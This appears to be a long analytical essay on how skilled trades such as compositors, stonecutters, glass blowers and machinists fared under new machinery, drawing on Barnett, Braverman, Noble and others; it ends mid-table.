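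Printers in the city's commercial shops, which produced books and other printed matter, did not get lifetime guarantees. About 1,200 of them shared the available jobs. After about nine months' work, a printer stepped aside for an unemployed colleague and lived on state benefits and payments from a union fund. Together these replaced about 80 per cent of his normal income. Those in work paid about 16 per cent of their wages into the fund.

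Many newspaper printers had served their apprenticeships in these commercial shops, so the two groups probably knew much the same about printing. The better explanation for their different fortunes is that a daily newspaper suffers at once if it misses an edition, while many commercial customers can wait or go elsewhere. The newspaper printers also had a veto they could trade for concessions. The difference between the two groups is one of the clearest signs in the craft's history that leverage mattered more than knowledge, although newspapers may also have been better able to afford a guarantee.

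### London's compositors and Wapping

The sociologist Cynthia Cockburn studied compositors at four London newspaper firms between mid-1979 and the end of 1981. Her book *Brothers* (1983) drew on interviews with fifty print craftsmen, according to Blackwell's. Until the mid-1970s these men had been skilled, well paid and secure. Many then retrained in phototypesetting and came to feel it was not proper work for a man.

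*Os homens e a geração de mudanças* (Cockburn, 1998), a Portuguese translation of the book's last chapter, combines several real cases into one compositor. He had always thought himself better than less skilled print workers. During the dispute that brought in phototypesetting, he worked as a milkman and felt degraded. Afterwards he did a job that people considered less skilled than his old one. He could look for new status in working with computers, or decide that skilled and unskilled men had never been so different. This composite illustrates how retraining could feel, but it doesn't show how many men felt that way.

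Retraining did not protect London's print workers in the long run. Like the New York printers, they held off computer typesetting at first. In 1978 a year-long dispute began at Times Newspapers over staff cuts and a plan to let journalists type their copy directly into the system. Blissett reports in *Fatally Divided?* that the workers won, because the owner settled to sell the company to Rupert Murdoch.

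The victory made union representatives in the production departments more confident in their own bargaining. Their national union, SOGAT, wanted members to accept more flexible work in return for job security, somewhat like the New York bargain. The production representatives at Murdoch's company, News International, refused and helped derail the policy. SOGAT mainly represented semi-skilled and clerical staff, while the compositors' union was the National Graphical Association, so the refusal does not show that compositors rejected the New York terms.

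In 1985 the company was fitting out a new plant at Wapping in east London, supposedly for a new paper. Maintenance workers had evidence that the plant could produce all of Murdoch's titles and that the company was hiring a separate workforce. Their branch called a meeting in June to share what they knew, but none of the production representatives came. When union officials later asked the company, managers firmly assured them that the rumours were false.

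The workers went on strike on 24 January 1986, and News International dismissed 5,500 of them. Hackney Museum's *The Wapping Dispute (1986-1987)* puts the number on strike at nearly 6,000. *The Wapping Dispute*, from the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, lists press-room workers, clerical staff and journalists as well as compositors. It says that 670 new printers at Wapping did the work of 6,800 people in Fleet Street, the old newspaper district. Typesetting computers can explain only part of that fall, because the company also had newer presses and no longer let the unions decide how many people worked each shift.

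The strikers could not stop the papers from coming out. The courts seized the unions' funds because the unions had persuaded workers at other firms to take action, which Parliament had recently made unlawful. The unions wanted a settlement, but Murdoch had little reason to hurry, according to a speaker at a seminar reported by History & Policy (2011). The unions gave up in February 1987.

The production representatives did not follow up the warning, which gives some support to the view that the craft lost its position through a lack of understanding. But they lacked information about their employer's plans, not an understanding of typesetting. If they had acted earlier, they might have won better terms, because in early 1985 the company still needed them to bring the papers out.

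### The Linotype and the computer compared

| | Linotype, from 1886 | Computer typesetting, from the 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Who entered most of the text | Trained printers | In the end, reporters, editors and advertising clerks |
| How much output depended on a printer's skill | A great deal | Very little |
| Newspaper market | Growing | Readership and advertising falling |
| Union policy in New York | Claim the machines for members | Delay, then trade consent for lifetime jobs |
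| Entry to the newspaper trade | Apprentices continued to join | No new apprentices after the 1960s |

The printers' union approached both generations of machines in much the same way, sending representatives to inspect them and making sure its members learned to run them. If understanding the machines were a good predictor of how the craft would fare, the second encounter should have turned out more like the first.

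The market was less favourable the second time. Hochwald points out that the Linotype spread more slowly than cold type and arrived when demand for newspapers was growing. By the 1980s readership and advertising were declining, though newspapers were still the largest industry in the United States in 1981, ahead of steel and cars. More readers would have meant more work for reporters and press operators, but hardly any for people who copied text.

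*Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft* (Wallace and Kalleberg, 1982) traces the loss of skill in American printing to falling profit margins after the Second World War, which led many large printing firms to adopt computerised typesetting. Falling margins help explain why employers wanted the change, but not why the printers could not take over the new machines, since publishers in the 1890s had also wanted to cut costs.

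The craft's loss to the computer also helps to explain why hand compositors had survived the Linotype and done well out of it. Samuel Gompers credited their union, while George Barnett credited their skill. In 1962 Big Six was strong enough to close down the city's newspapers, but it did not preserve the work once that skill had lost its value. This favours Barnett's explanation. But the union could still delay the computer and win good terms for existing members, so Gompers was right that its strength mattered.

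Newspaper delivery drivers worked in the same industry through the same years, but automation had not affected their work. Hochwald judged in 1988 that their union had become the most powerful in the business. The drivers had no special understanding of computers, but newspapers could not reach their readers without them.

### Did the union choose the wrong strategy?

Some people who knew the trade blame the union more than the computer. In *As the Ink Fades*, an interview with a former typesetter and shop steward, Neuschatz and Brown argue that the union lost power because it adapted more slowly than employers did.

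In 1923 the union's members voted to give up their claim to represent editorial staff, a decision that looks especially unfortunate in hindsight. The union had tried to organise reporters in the 1890s, partly because most of them could still set type by hand and might break a strike. Newer reporters could not work a Linotype, so the threat passed and the union lost interest. Half a century after the vote, the computer turned reporters into typesetters again, and by then they had their own union, the Newspaper Guild.

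The printers' union and the Guild planned to merge, and a combined union might have organised the low-paid workers, many of them women, in non-union cold-type shops. But the printers' executive board rejected the merger in 1981. About half of the Guild's members were women, and Hochwald attributes the rejection largely to the printers' view of themselves as members of a skilled men's craft. The printers then held talks with the Teamsters, a mostly male union of drivers and other workers, but turned them down too. In 1986 the printers merged with the Communications Workers of America, which represented telephone workers and whose members had also lost jobs to automation.

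A merger with the Guild would have given the printers powerful allies and might have kept their union a force in newspapers, but it is much less likely to have saved typesetting as a craft. Reporters would have had to insist that printers retype their stories, and they had little reason to do that for long.

Scholars disagree in a similar way about Wapping. According to Blissett, some think that new technology and a hostile government made the dispute unwinnable. Others blame divisions within and between the unions and tactical mistakes, including the decision to stop secondary action after the courts seized the unions' funds. Drawing on interviews with officials involved in the dispute, Blissett adds personal feuds between union leaders as another cause.

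In New York and London, strategy seems to have made a large difference to the people already in the trade, but little to whether the trade survived. Printers at the *Times* and *Daily News* in New York kept their wages, while thousands of print workers at News International in London lost their jobs. Newspapers in both cities stopped needing compositors. The comparison is imperfect because Wapping came twelve years later, under harsher labour laws and with an employer who had a complete plant ready. But the London unions also lost bargaining power because of that delay.

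### How long did the security last?

The New York guarantee outlived the contract that created it. The two sides renewed the agreement in 1984, with the guarantee intact, and again in 1987. Printers at other newspapers had similar promises, some of which lasted even longer. In Detroit, where newspaper unions called off a strike in 1997, a later contract still covered about 90 printers with lifetime jobs. According to the Communications Workers, the newspapers offered each of them $70,000, plus other benefits, to retire early voluntarily. The size of the offer suggests that the newspapers could not simply ignore the guarantee.

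Workers can trade leverage for security that outlasts it, if they act in time and get a contract they can enforce. The New York printers made this trade very late. If they had offered it in 1963, when the publishers could not yet print without them, they might have got more for their veto, though they would also have had less reason to give it up.

The 1974 contract protected working printers but did not preserve their occupation. Freeman calls it a "magnificent accomplishment" that a generation of printers remained secure for the rest of their working lives while their trade almost disappeared, but also concludes that New York's unions could not save such jobs for the next generation. Printing apprenticeships had often passed from father to son, but the contract gave the sons nothing, and within a few years the composing rooms were nearly empty.

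## Why did some skilled trades survive a machine while others did not?

Printers benefited from the Linotype but later lost their work to the computer, so a trade's fate evidently depends partly on the machine involved. After studying the Linotype, Barnett studied a planer for building stone and the machines that took over bottle-making in the United States. He then compared the machines to find out why some displaced far more skill than others.

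Barnett defined displacement of skill as losing the chance to sell an acquired skill at the pay it would have earned without the machine. A worker can suffer this without losing his job. For example, a glass blower who ends up minding a machine at a labourer's wage no longer earns anything extra for his training. For a whole trade, Barnett valued the loss as the total pay above an unskilled wage that its members would otherwise have earned in future years, with later years counting for less.

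### Five factors in the displacement of skill

Barnett thought five things determined how much skilled workers lost: how fast the machine spread, how easily workers could move within the trade, how much demand grew when the product got cheaper, how many hand workers' output each machine operator could match, and how useful the old skill was on the new machine.

In these trades, a machine that any manufacturer could buy or lease was fully in use within about five to ten years, which gave workers less time to adjust than earlier economists had expected. Even a slow spread helped only if the trade stopped training newcomers in the meantime. If it kept training them, the older workers gained a few more years at the old pay and the newcomers suffered the loss instead. Employers also tended to convert a whole plant at once, which could leave every hand worker in a town without work while the trade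 was still hiring elsewhere.

Many of those workers could not move to a branch of the trade that still used hand methods. A man who had specialised in fruit jars often could not make good beer bottles, and others had a house or family ties that kept them where they were. Older workers also found the new machines hard to learn.

Economists such as Thomas Malthus had argued that cheaper goods would usually sell so much better that the trade would need more workers. Barnett doubted this, because a machine reduces the labour in a product by a larger percentage than the price. For example, a machine might halve the 50 cents' worth of labour in a one-dollar article but add 5 cents for equipment. The price could then fall by 20 per cent, to 80 cents, but sales would have to double to keep everyone employed.

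The problem gets worse as a machine's displacing power rises, meaning the number of hand workers whose output one operator can match. Barnett quotes an extreme case from the economist Nassau Senior, who had seen a device in Birmingham that let one man cut the grooves in as many corkscrews as sixty men had before. Demand for corkscrews was unlikely to grow enough to keep all sixty men employed cutting grooves.

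Whether employers will pay for the old skill depends on costs as well as on how the machine works. An expensive machine costs its owner nearly the same each day however much it produces, so a skilled operator who can get much more out of it is worth his higher wage. But if the machine runs at the same speed whoever tends it, the employer has little reason to pay more than a labourer's wage.

Barnett gave most weight to a machine's displacing power and to how quickly it spread through the different parts of a trade. Both depended on engineering and could be very large, whereas growing demand and workers' mobility could rarely offset a big disturbance.

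### The stonecutters and the planer

Stonecutters shaped limestone, marble and sandstone for the outsides of buildings with hammer and chisel. Manufacturers had long used planing machines on paving stones, but the early ones moved too unevenly for anything finer. Around 1880 a new screw drive made the motion regular enough for flat building stone and ordinary mouldings. Stonecutters still did the carving, and cutting small pieces by hand was cheaper than mounting them on the machine.

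By about 1915 American firms were using some 1,000 planers on building stone, each doing the work of seven or eight cutters. Planers, air-driven tools and diamond-pointed saws together did work that would have taken at least 10,000 people by hand. The country had only 20,000 to 25,000 stonecutters in 1900, and Barnett estimated that about half had left the trade by 1915.

Lower prices did not save the stonecutters' jobs. Between the late 1880s and 1913, the price of Bedford limestone set in a Chicago building fell by nearly 40 per cent, from $1.85 to about $1.12 a cubic foot, but builders did not buy more cut stone, because concrete and terra cotta were competing for the same work. That competition also suggests that the planer did not cause all the job losses. Without the planer, stone would have been more expensive, and builders would probably have switched to other materials sooner.

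Chicago's stonecutters fought the planer harder than anyone. In 1896 they won a limit of eight hours a day on its use and a promise that stonecutters would gradually replace the labourers who ran it. Two years later they made contractors employ at least two hand cutters for each planer. Finally they refused to work in any yard that used one, and on 1 June 1899 all the planers in the city stopped, leaving more than $100,000 worth of machinery idle. The ban lasted about a year. During a strike across the building trades in 1900, the employers set up a rival union, which agreed to let them use machines without restriction.

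Other local branches tried to keep out stone that had been planed elsewhere. The national union supported them with a rule against shipping it to cities without planers, but relied on the branches near the quarries to follow the rule, and their members earned their living from those shipments. When a branch complained, the quarry branch often replied that it had not known where the stone was going and had already finished the job. The union repealed the rule in 1908. In St Louis, the stonecutters had the backing of a strong alliance of building unions and kept planers out until 1915.

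The union might have done better to claim the planer for its members, as the printers had claimed the Linotype. But even this would have saved few jobs, because by 1915 there was only about one planer operator for every ten stonecutters. It is also unclear how much a stonecutter's training helped in running the machine. Some firms paid stonecutters their full wage to run planers, while others trained labourers to do it.

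The stonecutters who stayed in the trade did surprisingly well. Their hourly pay rose by about 29 per cent between 1900 and 1914, based on joining two wage series that Barnett reproduces. Pay rose by 30 per cent for granite cutters, whose work was the most similar, and by 42 per cent for bricklayers. Other building unions helped the stonecutters enforce their rates. The surplus of workers also shrank quickly, partly because many stonecutters had always been immigrants who had learned the trade abroad, and fewer came when there was less work.

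There is little evidence of how well stonecutters understood the planer. Some insisted that planed stone soon crumbled, which was true only if the operator cut too deep. The secretary of one local union hoped to prove that machine-cut stone decayed, since proof would be a "splendid lever" against it. The quarry branches at Albion and Gouverneur correctly predicted that nobody could stop the machine, but they also had an interest in thinking so.

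### Two machines for making bottles

A team of three skilled men and four boys made bottles by hand. The blower gathered a lump of molten glass on the end of a pipe and partly blew it. He then lowered it into an iron mould and blew again until the glass filled the mould. A boy carried the bottle to another skilled man, who shaped its neck with tools.

The semi-automatic machine, which spread from 1898, blew the glass with compressed air. One man still gathered the glass, and a second cut it off and worked the lever that pressed and blew the jar. Together they made 4,300 quart fruit jars a day, while three hand blowers made 3,600, so each machine worker matched about 1.8 hand blowers. Later versions raised that ratio to about four.

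By 1905 manufacturers had about 250 of these machines, mostly running two shifts. Barnett calculated that they could have replaced 1,500 hand blowers, a quarter of the number working in 1897. Instead, the number of hand blowers grew from about 6,000 to 9,000. The machine could make only jars and wide-mouthed bottles, and Americans were buying more bottles of nearly every kind, largely for reasons unrelated to the machine. Blowers who moved to the machine probably earned only half their former pay at first, but by 1905 skilled machine workers earned as much as hand blowers.

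Barnett is inconsistent about how many jar blowers were displaced. He writes in one chapter that almost no displacement occurred and in another that it was considerable, because many jar blowers could not make other bottles well or would not move to where the work was. The trade had enough work for its members, but some blowers had a narrow skill that lost its value.

Michael Owens, a glass blower by trade, invented a far more damaging machine. It sucked the right amount of glass straight from the furnace tank and needed no skilled worker. In 1906 his company put the labour cost of a gross (144) of pint beer bottles at 10 cents, compared with $1.47 by hand. The machine's attendants earned 20 cents an hour when hand blowers were making about $7 a day. The attendants did not control the machine's speed, so a blower's skill would have added almost nothing.

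American factories had eight Owens machines in 1905–06 and 200 in 1916–17, and the newest produced nearly three times as much as the first. By 1917 one machine could do the work of 54 hand blowers, or about 18 for each attendant. The number of hand blowers fell from 9,000 in 1905 to 2,000 in 1917, although bottle production roughly doubled, from 12 million gross to an estimated 24 million. Another 2,000 people worked semi-automatic machines by then, up from 1,000. Making the 1917 output with 1905 methods would have taken about 20,000 skilled workers, five times as many as the industry employed.

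The losses would have come sooner if Owens's company had sold the machine freely. It licensed only selected manufacturers, each for particular kinds of bottle. The machine was also unsuited to small orders of unusual shapes. These limits gave the trade some time, but it used that time badly. Business was so good in 1907 that the union let employers take one apprentice for every ten blowers instead of one for every fifteen. Barnett thought reforming apprenticeship earlier would have kept at least a thousand people out of a dying craft.

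The union's president, Denis Hayes, had predicted much of this. In 1905 he told manufacturers that glass houses would soon "look more like machine shops" and that blowers would lose their jobs. But he expected the machine to make only heavy bottles, and by 1915 it was successfully making the light bottles pharmacists used. Even an accurate forecast would have been hard to act on in 1907, when employers could not find enough blowers.

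Manufacturers who still used hand labour argued that blowers could stop the machine by accepting lower pay. They said high hand wages made a new machine profitable while its inventors were still improving it. Allen's research supports a similar argument about the early power loom, but lower pay did not work for bottles. Even if the blowers had halved their price, a gross of beer bottles would still have cost about 73 cents by hand, compared with 10 cents by machine. The union's leaders did not believe the manufacturers' argument, but in 1909 they accepted cuts of 10 to 20 per cent on some bottles to keep the employers negotiating. Within a few years, machines were doing that work anyway.

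From about 1917, manufacturers also adopted devices that fed glass automatically into other bottle machines. These too needed little skill, but labourers' pay had risen by then to about half of a blower's, so employers were willing to pay slightly more for experienced glass workers. About a third of the 2,000 people who had worked semi-automatic machines found jobs on the new devices, usually at much lower pay than before.

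### The mule spinners

British cotton spinners kept their position working with a machine that employers had hoped would make skilled labour unnecessary. The spinning mule drew out and twisted cotton using hundreds of spindles on a moving carriage. On early mules, a skilled spinner pushed the carriage back by hand and guided the thread as it wound on. In the 1820s, manufacturers troubled by strikes asked Richard Roberts, a Manchester engineer who also built iron looms, for a mule that would do both jobs automatically.

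The self-acting mule worked, but the men who ran it became "minders" rather than cheap labourers. Each minder was in charge of a pair of mules and of assistants called piecers, who tied broken threads. *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* (Lazonick, 1981) compares British and American spinning and notes that Lancashire employers and piecers both tried to undermine this arrangement and failed. Its wage figures for the 1890s imply that a minder in Oldham earned slightly more than twice as much per hour as his senior assistant.

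Besides operating the mules, minders kept them running well, supervised the piecers, and usually paid the piecers out of their own piece-rate earnings. An employer who got rid of the minders would have had to organise all this in some other way. The minders also had a strong union, which negotiated detailed piece-rate lists with employers. It is hard to tell whether the union or the supervisory work protected them more, because each made the other more valuable.

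Mule spinners' job security also depended on which machines the mills bought. Ring frames, which spun continuously and did not need a mule spinner, spread much faster in New England than in Lancashire. They saved labour in both places, and Lazonick calculates that differences in this saving explain hardly any of the gap in adoption. Spinners with much the same knowledge could therefore have different prospects, depending on which machines their employers chose.

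### The trades compared

The table compares these cases with the weavers and compositors. Displacing power is the number of hand workers whose output one operator could match, except for the power loom, where it is the number per loom.

| Trade and machine | Understanding | Organisation | Displacing power | Demand for the product | Reuse of old skill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers, power loom | Good grasp of the motions; little early foresight | Weak | 1–3 | Growing fast | Little, because mills hired other workers | Lasting poverty; trade almost disappeared |
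| American compositors, Linotype | Learned to run it; leaders foresaw its effects | Strong | About 4 | Growing fast | High | Most kept their position |
| New York compositors, computer | Learned to run it; foresaw the threat | Strong | No comparable figure | Falling | Very little | Newspaper printers kept their pay; craft disappeared |
| Stonecutters, planer | Little evidence; views divided | Strong in some cities | 7–8 | Flat | Small | Half left; the rest kept their pay |
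| Glass blowers, semi-automatic machine | Could learn to run it | Fairly strong, but two rival unions | About 2, later 4 | Growing fast | Moderate | Little lasting harm |
| Glass blowers, Owens machine | President foresaw job losses but not their extent | Very strong | 18 | Growing fast | None | Most lost their trade |
| British mule spinners, self-acting mule | Ran and adjusted it daily | Strong | No comparable figure | Growing | Moderate, plus supervision | Kept their position |

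The two bottle machines make the most useful comparison because the same craft faced both within about ten years. The blowers knew at least as much about glass in 1917 as in 1905, and their union was stronger. But the second machine could displace far more workers and did not need their skill. The different outcomes are hard to explain if understanding protected the blowers.

The weavers fared far worse than the compositors, even though the machine they faced replaced fewer people, so they do not fit Barnett's view that displacing power usually matters most. Overcrowding in their trade had already ruined their pay, and mill owners then gave the machine jobs to others.

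Whether a machine reused the workers' skill fits the seven outcomes better than any other column in the table, provided that reuse means employers paid for the skill, not just that it would have been useful. But seven cases are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. For example, a machine that needs no skilled operator is also likely to replace many people. Reuse also depends partly on what workers do, since the stonecutters lost some chances to run the planer by fighting it. A machine that reuses a craft's skill may still need far fewer people who have it, as in Melbourne.

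### Why a strong union could not save the blowers

The blowers' history suggests that a strong union does not guarantee leverage. In 1907 nearly nine-tenths of American hand blowers and semi-automatic machine workers belonged to their union. It negotiated wages and rules with manufacturers across the country every year, and it closed union factories throughout July and August so that nobody had to work beside a furnace in the summer heat.

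The Owens machines ran all year with unskilled attendants. The summer stop therefore hurt only the manufacturers who still employed union members, and in 1917 the union gave up the stop in exchange for compulsory holidays taken in turn. A national strike of hand blowers would likewise have shut down Owens's competitors and sent their customers to him.

The leverage account can explain the blowers' defeat if it treats employers' dependence on workers as the source of leverage and organisation as a means of using it. This risks circular reasoning, because it is easy to decide after a trade has collapsed that nobody needed it. The account is only worth testing if someone could have measured the dependence before the collapse. This was possible for the blowers, since anyone could have learned by 1906 that the Owens machine needed no skilled operator and cut the labour cost of a beer bottle by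 more than 90 per cent.

Barnett concluded that union policy had little effect on how many people a machine displaced. His evidence does not fully support this, because every trade he studied had an old and powerful union. He could compare strong unions with each other, but not with trades that had no union. The Toronto disputes over women operators suggest that a union could at least influence who got the machine jobs.

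Barnett found that unions were better at protecting the pay of members who still had work. The stonecutters managed this even with thousands of displaced cutters looking for jobs. The blowers' average daily pay, however, fell from about $7 to $6 between 1907 and 1917, while union wage rates in general rose by 27 per cent, so they lost about a third of their pay relative to other union workers. Barnett attributed the difference mainly to their employers. Stone contractors had little money tied up in equipment, and other building unions helped to enforce the stonecutters' rates. The bottle manufacturers who still depended on blowers had invested heavily in plants that would become almost worthless if hand labour stayed expensive, so they threatened to break with the union unless it accepted pay cuts.

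### Are the famous cases typical?

Historians may have chosen unusually dramatic cases. Weavers who starved and unions that went on strike left petitions, journals and official inquiries. A trade that shrank quietly while its members found other jobs left much less to study. The cases in the table could therefore exaggerate how much skilled workers usually lose when demand for their work falls.

Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, avoided this problem by choosing occupations based on how much they had shrunk. They used American government handbooks to find occupations in which US employment fell by more than 25 per cent between 1984 and 2016, such as typists, telephone operators and some kinds of machine fitter. They then used Swedish records to follow people who were aged 25 to 36 and working in those occupations in 1985. Because they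 measured the decline in America, the factors that affected Swedish workers' pay were less likely to also determine which occupations counted as declining.

The main difficulty was that people in declining occupations might have earned less anyway. On average, they had less schooling, and the men had lower scores on military aptitude tests. Edin and colleagues therefore compared them with people of the same sex, age, education, earnings and county. These controls largely removed the differences in test scores and family background.

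Over the 28 years to 2013, workers in declining occupations earned about 5 per cent less in total than similar workers elsewhere, or about 2 per cent less than those in similar occupations and industries. They also lost two to six months of employment. Edin and colleagues treat these averages as upper limits on the harm, because workers in the other occupations probably gained from new technology, and those gains would widen the gap. The lowest-paid third within each occupation lost more, 8 to 11 per cent of their earnings. Annual losses were greatest during recessions, as they were for the compositors in the 1890s.

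Most people avoided large losses by changing occupation. Only 29 per cent of the whole sample still worked in their 1985 occupation in 2013, and the share was lower among those who had been in declining occupations. This fits Barnett's emphasis on mobility, although he was concerned with moves within a trade, and the Swedish workers often left theirs.

The study is a useful corrective, but modern Sweden differs greatly from Lancashire in 1820. Swedish workers had strong unions, public retraining programmes and an economy with rising pay. A 25 per cent fall in employment over three decades also gives people much more time to adjust than the blowers had, when nearly four in five hand jobs disappeared in twelve years. When Edin and colleagues counted only steeper declines, they usually found larger losses. They did not measure how well anyone understood the technology, so their results cannot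 test the comprehension account directly. But the results suggest that the weavers and blowers lost far more than most people in a shrinking occupation, and that having another job to go to can protect a worker whose skill nobody wants any more.

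## When did knowing the work give workers power?

The strongest historical case for the comprehension account comes from employers who tried to take knowledge away from their workers, which they would hardly have done if that knowledge gave workers no power. Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who promoted "scientific management", explained how employers could do this.

### Taylor's plan to collect what workers knew

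Taylor (1911), in *Principles of Scientific Management*, described a large factory with 500 to 1,000 workers in 20 to 30 trades. The workers had learned their methods from one another, hardly anyone had written them down, and any one task might be done in fifty or a hundred ways. He called this knowledge "the principal asset or possession of every tradesman". Foremen had usually been excellent workers themselves, but they knew much less than their workers combined.

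A manager who did not know how long a job should take could not tell whether anyone was working hard. Taylor claimed that in 19 out of 20 factories, workers went as slowly as they dared while pretending to work fast.

He wanted managers to gather this knowledge, turn it into rules and formulas, and teach the best method to everyone. Planners in an office would write out each worker's task at least a day ahead, with the method and a time limit. Workers who finished on time would earn 30 to 100 per cent more than usual.

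Taylor's first example was at the Bethlehem Steel Company, where labourers carried 92-pound bars of iron up a plank into railway wagons. Each man loaded about 12½ tons a day for $1.15. Taylor calculated that a first-class man could load 47 tons, and offered $1.85 for it. The man's pay would rise by 61 per cent, but the company's labour cost would fall from about 9 cents a ton to about 4. The job took so little skill that managers had no craft secrets to collect. They got the better deal because they had worked out how much one strong man could carry.

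Taylor also claimed that the workers best suited to a job could not understand the science behind it. This is hard to reconcile with his admission that tradesmen knew more about their work than their managers did.

### Braverman's argument

Harry Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), used Taylor's programme to explain how workers had lost power. He starts from the premise that an employer buys a worker's time, not a fixed amount of work. According to *Sociocultural Systems*, a university guide to theories like his, workers want to save their energy and employers want to use it, so their interests conflict. The employer therefore needs to control how people work and how fast.

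Workers have much of that control as long as only they know how to do the job. This is the best-supported step in the argument because even Taylor, who wanted the opposite outcome, agreed with it.

Managers respond by collecting the knowledge and doing the planning themselves, which leaves workers to follow instructions. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. In his view, Taylor studied "the adaptation of labor to the needs of capital" rather than work in general. Once managers have the plan, they can split a craft into simple tasks and hire lower-paid people to do them. The craft workers then lose their say over the work and their ability to demand good pay.

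The conclusion depends on whether managers can collect workers' knowledge, and on whether new technology creates skilled jobs as fast as it removes them. *Deciphering Prometheus* (Spenner, 1983) reviewed research on how the skill level of work had changed. Studies of the whole economy suggested little net change, while case studies found both increases and decreases. These findings are evidence against a general decline, but an average can hide large losses. *Deskilling among Manufacturing Production Workers* raises a similar problem with more recent research, which often relies on white-collar workers' share of total wages and so may miss differences among blue-collar workers.

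Even if every step is right, Braverman's argument only partly supports the comprehension account. In his argument, craft workers who lose control of the planning earn less because employers can then replace them more easily, so their knowledge matters mainly because it gives them bargaining power.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut pieces of metal into precise parts. Until the 1950s, a skilled machinist usually guided the cut with cranks and levers and judged it by hand, ear and eye. *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979) describes how machinists used this control to limit their output, for instance to keep employers from cutting piece rates. Noble cites the sociologist Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop in the 1940s. When the superintendent there demanded 25 or 30 parts by eleven o'clock, the machinists laughed,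 and the superintendent himself had to grin.

After the Second World War, engineers looked for ways to automate these machines while keeping them easy to switch from making one part to another. General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing the tape back made the machine repeat them.

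John Parsons, an aircraft subcontractor in Michigan, came up with numerical control, the rival system. He persuaded the US Air Force to pay for it in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working machine three years later. A programmer turned the drawing of a part into a mathematical description, then into a path for the cutting tool, and then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions on a tape. Nobody had to make the first part by hand, so the planning could move from the shop floor to an office.

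The historian David Noble argued, in this essay and in his book *Forces of Production* (1984), that managers preferred numerical control partly because it gave them power over machinists. An engineer who had worked on both systems at General Electric told him that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds and output, whereas numerical control put management in charge. Someone who saw a demonstration of record-playback asked for a machine "that will do what we say, not what we do". General Electric had started its automation project soon after machinists led the biggest strike in its history, in 1946.

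Noble also asked two managers in Connecticut why machine operators could not write their own programs. They said operators would not know how to set cutting speeds or understand the programming language. He pointed out that operators already adjusted the speeds and could often read the coded tapes. The managers agreed, and one then admitted that they did not want operators to write the programs.

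These remarks are good evidence that managers liked the extra control, but weaker evidence that it was the deciding factor, because the engineers were recalling choices from twenty or thirty years earlier.

### Cost and precision

Numerical control could also make parts that record-playback could not. Noble conceded that the Air Force wanted complex parts, such as the curved surfaces of aircraft wings, that were beyond both record-playback and hand methods. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) reports that the first machines made helicopter parts with a precision that even skilled operators could not easily match. Numerical control was also expected to save more on the templates and holding devices that machinists used. An aircraft manufacturer that trusted its machinists completely therefore still had reason to choose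 numerical control. The advantage was less clear for simpler parts, because record-playback was also accurate to a thousandth of an inch, according to Noble.

The early machines were too expensive for most firms, so low cost cannot explain the original choice of numerical control. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading the technology between 1949 and 1959, and committed to buying more than 100 machines for its contractors. But from the late 1960s, Japanese toolmakers built cheaper, less precise versions for ordinary manufacturers, which sold around the world. Their success suggests that numerical control had economic advantages that did not depend on American military money. Record-playback might have had such advantages too, but its makers had given up on it by then.

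Most academic reviewers praised *Forces of Production*, according to *David F. Noble* (2011), a memorial essay in *Technology and Culture*. The labour historian David Brody, who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, thought that Noble's dogmatism damaged his case. Another historian, Merritt Roe Smith, complained that Noble had disregarded economic explanations. Control over workers and cost are hard to separate as motives, since a manager who no longer depends on skilled machinists can also pay lower wages. Control over workers was probably a motive, especially at large firms with militant unions, but the Air Force's technical demands might well have led to numerical control without that motive.

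### Who programmed the machines?

Managers got much less control than they had hoped. Drills drifted, cutting edges wore down, and metal sprang back when operators released it from the clamps, so operators had to keep adjusting the machines to get usable parts. Many manufacturers first put unskilled people on the machines, then quickly saw their mistake and raised the skill requirements.

Operators could also use a dial to slow the machine, and in some shops Noble found every dial set at 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed speed. Some managers responded by writing programs that ran at 130 per cent. Others locked the dials, but then the operators could not make the corrections needed to make good parts. Noble criticised Braverman for assuming that the technology would work as managers intended.

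Surveys suggest that many machinists had some part in the programming. Kelley's *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation* (1989) studied American plants of various sizes and found that white-collar and blue-collar workers shared control. Her *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) used a 1986–87 national survey of production managers in 21 industries. Blue-collar workers were most likely to program the machines in small plants owned by small firms, even after she allowed for differences in technology and markets, so the technology alone evidently did not determine who did the programming.

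B. Kuttner, president of the Michigan company Computer Tool and Die Systems, made a similar point in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, writing that he had never seen a firm adopt numerical control successfully without an experienced machinist in charge. He also cited an estimate by the National Machine Tool Builders Association that small machine shops had about 90 per cent of the machines. The journalist James Fallows replied that in a 1983 survey, plants with more than 100 employees had 60 per cent of them. If Fallows and Kelley are both right, most of the machines were probably in the larger plants, where machinists had less chance to program them.

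Noble compared two factories that made similar products with the same types of machine. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit the machines' programs, and managers often locked the controls. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators routinely edited the programs and sometimes changed their whole structure. A programmer then approved the corrected tape. One programmer told Noble that "the operator knows best".

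To prepare for computers, the Norwegian Iron and Metalworkers' Union hired the government-run Norwegian Computing Center in 1971 to study the new systems without the employers' involvement. The project led to textbooks for union representatives and a new post, the data shop steward. At Kongsberg, the steward checked each new system for features that would let managers monitor individual workers.

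Kongsberg is the best evidence here that understanding the machines can protect workers, because a union cannot object to a monitoring feature it has not noticed. But this union was also the most powerful industrial union in Norway, and the law gave it a right to information. The workers at Lynn had some power too, since a strike had shut their plant for a month in 1965. The Norwegians' technical knowledge may therefore explain some of the difference in outcomes, though they still needed their union's strength to act on what they found. Noble thought the arrangement was unusual even for Norway.

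### The same skill held by 10 workers and by 1,000

Understanding a machine is different from having knowledge that production needs and few other people can supply. Suppose, for example, that an employer needs 10 people with a certain skill. Each adds £100 a day to the employer's income, before wages, and could earn £40 a day in other work.

| Workers with the skill | Workers the employer needs | Daily loss if one refuses to work | Daily loss if all refuse | Likely daily pay |
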